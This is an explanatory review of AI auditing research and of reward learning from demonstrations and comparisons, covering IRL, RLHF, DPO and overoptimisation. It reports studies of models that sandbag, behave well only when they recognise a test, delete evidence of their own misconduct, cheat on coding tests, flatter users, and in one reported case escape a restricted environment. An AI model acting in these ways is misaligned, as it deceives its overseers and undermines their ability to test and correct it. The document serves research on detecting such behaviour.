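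An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each run. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The team then added one tool at a time. Five of the tools used the model's internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a logit lens (which shows the most likely next words as predicted from a middle layer), an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activity) and two kinds of steering.

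| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success from tools using internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, the average gain was therefore close to zero. Much of the reason was that steering the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. The average gain from the other four tools was about three points.

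Some black-box tools, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers, did much better. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model had to continue plain text without the usual chat format, to 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and to 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of its reply. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked there, which gave the agent the clue it needed. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

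The sparse autoencoder helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with it and 1 of 16 without it, because features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. Forcing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model writing the prompts, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

These figures probably overstate how well the black-box tools work. The tools helped mostly with the models trained on documents, where having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs. That task closely resembles the training, and a model whose flaw arose by accident would have no such documents to recite. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

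Planted flaws may also be unusually easy for white-box tools to find, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's activity. But a better investigator might get more out of the tools. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

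### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, so the benchmark does not penalize an auditor for being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, also included harmless models. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

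One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove the ability was still there. The other three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a second team, had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart and were not allowed to train the models. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

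Linear probes for deception gave better evidence than the models' answers did. Both sandbaggers (models that deliberately underperform) could imitate a weaker model well enough to defeat black-box methods, but the probes correctly indicated deception in one of them across many tests. However, the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as using double negatives, and the auditors found it hard to judge which signals to trust.

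In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but harmless models sometimes improved too, and the auditors' final score was only two out of five, the same as if they had called every model a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which does not require knowing which models are sandbagging. The study had only one team of auditors and a few models, so a general error rate cannot be estimated from it.

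Anthropic's own audit did better, but on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of whether an audit would catch a model that conceals its aims.

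### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests published in September, describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. During training, the model had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test. It almost never misbehaved when it made such remarks, which raised the question of how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

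The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for features that were more active in the final version of the model than in an early one. On tests of misbehaviour, the features whose activity increased most included those for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The auditors also computed directions from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the model's activity after "The following is a real scenario" from its activity after "The following is a fictional scenario".

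They then suppressed these directions one at a time by subtracting a multiple of each from the model's activity at every token, a method called steering. They adjusted the strength by hand, because weak steering had no visible effect and strong steering made the model incoherent.

Their main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence while nobody was keeping records. They repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

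| Scenarios | Model mentions a test, unaltered | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, an unaltered Claude refused to delete files that showed its own misconduct. When researchers suppressed a direction in its activations associated with being tested, it deleted them. Claude had not mentioned a test in its original answer, so an auditor who read only that answer would have had no reason to doubt the refusal.

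Suppressing ten randomly chosen features never caused misbehaviour on the main test, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself. But a direction could combine the idea of a test with something about ethical behaviour, and suppressing it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the sentences nor the features refer to good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Without suppression, the four features only weakly predicted which responses from an earlier version involved misbehaviour.

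The altered model still behaved no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the research scenarios. The newer model's ability to recognise tests therefore probably explains some, but not all, of its improvement. The auditors found no features for deception or secrecy that had grown, but warned that this did not prove there were none.

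The finding does not seem to have affected the release. Anthropic based its explanation of that decision on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and released the model with the safeguards required by the results. In response to the white-box audit, the company called for more realistic tests and recommended that white-box audits become standard.

### Later Claude models

When auditing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again suppressed signs of a test, and examined the model's features in cases where the model had left out information that reflected badly on the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the next version could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected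 its behaviour so far.

The most striking results concern Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity across many reinforcement learning transcripts and studied the features behind destructive actions. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* reports that one of the company's researchers described signals of manipulation and concealment that did not always show in the model's responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier version escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites.

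Anthropic did not at first offer Mythos Preview to the public because, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, the model could find security flaws in widely used software. The decision is therefore not evidence that a white-box finding stopped a release. An outsider can also see that publicising an escape is bad without looking inside the model. The features would add most where a suspicious action has an innocent explanation, but their value there depends a good deal on reading them correctly.

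### Compared with reading the transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how much such readings add when nobody has planted the behaviour. An AI system searched a model's ordinary answers for unexpected behaviour, proposed a cause, and tested it by editing the prompt and collecting 30 answers per prompt. In one case, the model made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake.

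Other agents then predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the model's internal activity in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting agents. The tools usually described the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour.

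This matters because Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most of the case studies include no comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so a reader cannot tell how much the tools contributed. The behaviours in their own test were mostly simple, and a tool might do better on deliberate deception, but they still conclude that claims about causes based on these tools are only suggestive. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments provide stronger evidence about causes because the auditors changed the model's internal activity and measured the effect.

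Most of this evidence, including the negative results, comes from Anthropic or people it supports. The developer chooses which findings to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat experiments on the internals of a closed model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, adds that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

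### The 2027 goal

In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks.

The published results fall far short of this goal. In the largest comparison, white-box tools added almost nothing on average, and even the best black-box tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. These results may understate what interpretability can do, because the agent used a small model and Anthropic may have better methods in-house. But reliable detection would also require few false alarms, and harmless habits misled the probes in the sandbagging game. With at most 15 months left, the goal looks unlikely to be met.

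It would also be hard to verify, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit found. Amodei was more confident about a longer period, and bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He worried that such AI might arrive sooner, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

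## Inferring rewards from demonstrations and comparisons

Reward learning is meant to give a system the right goal from the start, whereas auditors look for unwanted goals in already trained models. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even putting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward function if the robot has only camera images.

The older approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with behaviour and asked which reward functions it would maximise, reversing the usual order of reinforcement learning.

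Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot that blindly repeated a recorded drive would fail on a highway, because the traffic is different every time. A preference for keeping a safe distance would still apply in new traffic.

### Three squares and many goals

Suppose a robot watches its owner in a corridor of three squares. The owner walks from square 1 to square 2 to square 3 and stays there. At each step the owner could have stayed put or moved to a neighbouring square. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the rewards for spending one step in each square, and let each step count half as much as the one before. The total reward from each square onwards is then

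- square 3: *r*₃ + *r*₃/2 + *r*₃/4 + … = 2*r*₃
- square 2: *r*₂ + ½ × 2*r*₃ = *r*₂ + *r*₃
- square 1: *r*₁ + ½ × (*r*₂ + *r*₃)

Ng and Russell's condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives for robotics students, is that every step must lead to a total at least as high as any other available step would. In the corridor, this reduces to two inequalities:

*r*₂ ≤ *r*₃ and *r*₁ ≤ (*r*₂ + *r*₃)/2

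Infinitely many reward functions satisfy both. They fit the walk equally well but disagree about what the owner would want if someone locked the door to square 3:

| *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ | Meaning | Where to wait if square 3 is locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Only square 3 matters | Either square |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | Square 2 is almost as good | Square 2 |
| 0.4, 0, 1 | Square 1 is second best | Square 1 |
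| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing matters | Either square |

The reward function in the last row fits any behaviour at all, because if nothing matters, every walk is as good as every other.

The early papers chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If all three rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule gives 0, 0, 1. That is a sensible guess, but the walk is also consistent with the owner liking square 2.

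### Matching a driver without knowing the goal

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do well without identifying the right reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car. A driver's total expected reward is then

*w* · *μ*

where *w* lists the weights and *μ* lists how much of each feature the driver accumulates, with later moments counting for less. If a robot's *μ* is within a distance *ε* of the expert's, its total reward is within *ε* of the expert's too, for every set of weights up to a fixed size. The robot can therefore match the features without learning the weights. The algorithm works as follows:

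1. Start with a random policy and calculate its *μ*.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is below *ε*, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and return to step 2.

To test this, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five. In the nasty style, the human driver was colliding about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%.

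The inferred weights were less reliable. In one style, the driver was indifferent to collisions, staying in the middle lane and ignoring all other cars, but the weights gave collisions a small positive reward. Abbeel and Ng do not claim that the weights are correct, and the error did no harm on that simulated road, but it could if a robot used the same weights somewhere else. The method also relied on people to choose the features and, in these experiments, to pick the final policy from the candidates.

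### Choosing by maximum entropy

The corridor calculation assumes that the owner never makes a mistake. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this with a probability for every path:

P(path) = e^*R*(path) / (sum of e^*R* over all possible paths)

Here *R* is the total reward along a path. Better paths are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. Of the many probability distributions that would match the features seen in the demonstrations, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it is as spread out as the match allows. It therefore adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the demonstrations.

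In two steps from square 1, the owner can take five different paths, only one of which reaches square 3. If only square 3 has a reward, *r*, and later steps aren't discounted, the owner takes that path with probability e^*r*/(e^*r* + 4). With *r* = 0 this is 20%, so the all-zero reward no longer fits an owner who nearly always goes to square 3. If the owner goes there on nine walks out of ten, the best fit is e^*r* = 36, or *r* ≈ 3.6.

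Some ambiguity remains, because adding 1 to the reward of every square raises the total reward of every two-step path by 2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity does not matter, because the owner's preferences also stay the same.

The method suits noisy records of real behaviour. The team applied it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and used the result to recommend routes that included some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. But the method treats mistakes as random, with serious ones less likely than minor ones, while people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Someone who eats dessert every evening despite wanting to stop will look like someone who wants dessert.

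### Goals and errors

If people always acted optimally, more observation would remove most of the ambiguity. For example, the robot could lock the door to square 3 and see where the owner waits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation does not remove the ambiguity if the robot also doesn't know how rational the owner is.

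They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

*π* = *p*(*R*)

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. The walk along the corridor has at least these explanations:

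| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|
| To be in square 3 | Chooses the best path |
| To avoid square 3 | Always chooses the worst path |
| Nothing | Walks by habit |
| To take exactly the steps taken | Chooses whatever is best at each step |

With planners of these kinds, all four explanations can match the owner's behaviour in every other corridor too. A machine acting on the owner's behalf could therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy such a machine follows, it loses at least half as much under some reward function as the worst policy could.

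The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not help. It measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The explanation "walks by habit" consists of the policy and a reward of zero, which takes almost no extra code, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation that the owner wants exactly the steps taken is about as simple. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so an explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

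A realistic explanation is probably more complex, since it has to include details of human bias, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character.

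They reply that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones would be enough. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the owner who hates square 3 and the one who wants nothing, but not an owner who wants exactly the steps taken and never errs. Ruling out that owner requires some knowledge of which mistakes people make. Other researchers have assumed that people have particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, or have started from a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the data.

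Inferring goals is therefore still worth pursuing, but the theorem means that more data and computing power cannot replace a model of human error. If that model is wrong, a machine can assign a high probability to the wrong goal.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person does not know a robot is watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. The paper adds that a robot should not adopt its owner's reward function, since it would then want coffee for itself.

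They proposed a game for two players, a person and a robot. At each step both act, and both receive the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, and *θ* describes what the person wants. Both players start out knowing how likely each value of *θ* is, but only the person knows the true value. The robot always aims to give the person what they want, so it has a reason to learn *θ*, and the person has a reason to teach it.

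In their example, the person makes two office supplies and then the robot makes many more. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple 1 − *θ*, with every *θ* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better:

| The person makes | Value | The robot's estimate of *θ* | The robot makes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
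| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

Considered alone, making two staples is the best action, but it misleads the robot about how strong the person's preference is. By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's later work. The best demonstration is therefore not always the best performance, and a robot that assumes it is may misread a person who is trying to teach it.

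The team tested this on a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. Robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that simply collected the most reward. An algorithm produced both kinds, so the experiment does not show how well people teach.

The game is also hard to solve, because the original solution method becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible goals grows. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the person is rational, which makes it possible to solve larger problems. But the robot still needs a model of how the person's actions depend on *θ*, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. An ideal solution also requires both players to follow a strategy fixed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell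 and colleagues accept is infeasible with real people.

### Comparing short clips

Demonstrations are no use if nobody can perform the task. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but anyone can recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare clips of a robot's own attempts. Three processes run at the same time:

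1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the score that a reward model gives its actions.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to predict the person's answers.

The reward model is a network that scores each moment of a clip. Adding up the scores gives totals *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two clips, and the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952 turns these into a probability that the person prefers clip 1:

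P(1 preferred to 2) = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

Suppose the totals are 1.2 and 0.2. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 about 1.22, so the probability is 3.32/(3.32 + 1.22) ≈ 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person prefers clip 2, it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% prediction to about 71%.

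"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people to compare pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. This was a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
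| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, with large differences between games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly successful, but confused by changes of background |

In the ordinary version of Enduro, where the aim is to overtake other cars, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's score. An agent playing at random seldom overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But in Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

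The system was trained with human feedback only once per task, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves for the three new behaviours and two of the robotics tasks. But the method needed little human effort. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, taking three to five seconds for each answer. The team estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

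The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team collected them only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training can correct such behaviour as it appears.

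### Robots, cars and language models

Demonstrations remain important in robotics and driving in 2026, but developers often use them to train a network to copy people's actions without inferring a reward function. Such copying was already a large part of the field when Toner and Acharya surveyed it in 2022, although two of the three most-cited works they found on reward learning were the 2000 and 2004 papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Larger datasets have probably weakened the original argument against copying, since a network trained on a great deal of traffic data encounters fewer entirely new situations. The argument for inferring a reward is stronger when a robot must outperform its teachers or work under very different conditions.

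Driving demonstrations are also easy to collect, because people produce them whenever they drive. Collecting comparisons means first letting a system drive badly, which is safe only in a simulator. For language models, comparisons are easier to collect. A model can write two answers to the same question in seconds and at no risk, and a person can usually say which is better much faster than they could write a good one. People can also recognise an answer that is better than any they could write, whereas training a model to copy their answers would tend to hold it to their level. Comparisons also address mistakes the model actually makes, which expert demonstrations may never show.

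Demonstrations and comparisons can be combined. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method by Ibarz and colleagues that first trains an agent on demonstrations, then adds comparisons between those demonstrations and the agent's attempts, assuming the person's attempt is always better. Developers of language assistants also commonly train on written examples before they collect comparisons.

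Learning from comparisons still requires a model of human error. The Bradley-Terry formula treats people's mistakes as random and more common when two options are close in value. If judges consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher, and more comparisons from the same judges will reinforce this error.

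## Language assistants trained on human preferences

A language model only continues text until developers train it to be helpful. When someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an assistant that follows instructions. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues had used for robots and games and applies them to written answers.

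### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which answer in each pair they preferred, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
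3. The model from step 1 wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

The third step tries to maximise

mean of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) ] + γ × mean of [ log π(*t*) ]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The probability of that answer is π(*y*|*x*) under the model in training and π₀(*y*|*x*) under the model from step 1. The term with β penalizes drift from the step 1 model. If training has made an answer eight times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.08, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the score by 0.21. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

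In the last term, *t* is ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 was first trained on, and γ sets the term's weight. Without this term, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a drop in performance an "alignment tax". Adding the term reversed most of the drop.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The prompts came from customers whose data had played no part in training. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information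 from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but it was no better without that request and much worse when asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased than GPT-3.

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging was partly a side effect of telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

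### Direct preference optimisation

Step 3 is expensive and hard to tune, because the model has to keep writing new answers while a second network scores them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. If γ is zero, the objective above has an exact solution for any given reward:

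π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

The best model therefore takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But solving the equation for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( π\*(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) + β log *Z*(*x*)

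The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, *Z*(*x*) is the same and cancels out. A developer can therefore calculate the difference from the language model's own probabilities and train the model directly on people's choices. For a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, the loss is

−log σ( β log[ π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ] − β log[ π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*) ] )

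where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers *y*₁ is 50%. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of *y*₁ and halves that of *y*₂. The difference is then 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, and the predicted chance rises to 67%.

The 2023 paper reports results similar to or better than those of RLHF, with almost no tuning. Later evidence does not settle which method is better. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) started from an open model that averaged 54.1 on a set of common tests. Direct preference optimisation had raised this average to 60.3, and their best reinforcement learning run scored higher still. But they chose that run from many settings and stages of training, which biases the comparison towards reinforcement learning.

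### Judgements from written principles

Both methods need many comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces some of the people who supply them. Developers write a short list of principles, and a language model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Its choices then train the reward model as human choices would. Anthropic used no human labels for harmfulness, although people still judged helpfulness.

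One advantage of written principles is that anyone can read them, whereas the preferences of 40 contractors are spread over thousands of rankings. Developers can also change the objective without collecting new labels. But an AI judge may apply a sensible principle in a way its developers did not intend. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta with values such as supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small Llama model against judges whose written criteria either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised the value than when they played it down. The team had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not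 how common it is.

### The overoptimisation law

A reward model predicts human judgements imperfectly, so an answer can get a high score without being good. Measuring how the gap between score and quality changes as training optimises the score further would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model and treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They could then optimise against a small model and check every answer with the gold one.

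The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the original model is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Taking the square root gives a distance *d*. The average gold score, set to zero for the original model, closely followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

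The coefficient *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly further optimisation cancels it. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true score peaks at a distance of 5 and is back to zero at 10:

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10⁴⁴ | 0 |

Best-of-*n* can't reach the last two rows in practice, so these coefficients only illustrate the shape of the curve. The experiments went up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2, and the gold score could rise and then fall within that range. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula before they had seen results for more than 1,000 answers, and it also fit the later results for larger numbers.

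For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with different coefficients. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, so distances cannot be compared between the two methods.

Random errors in the reward model would make the true score rise more slowly than the predicted one, but under simple assumptions they would not make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, if the longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds.

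Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. If developers collect fresh comparisons in *k* rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of *b* *d* log *k*, but the team did not test this.

For a given amount of drift, the gold score was about the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

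Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

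### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour, called sycophancy, showed what can go wrong when the reward favours the wrong thing. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account includes no figures for the effect of each change.

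Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial was likely to favour the same behaviour that the new signal had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

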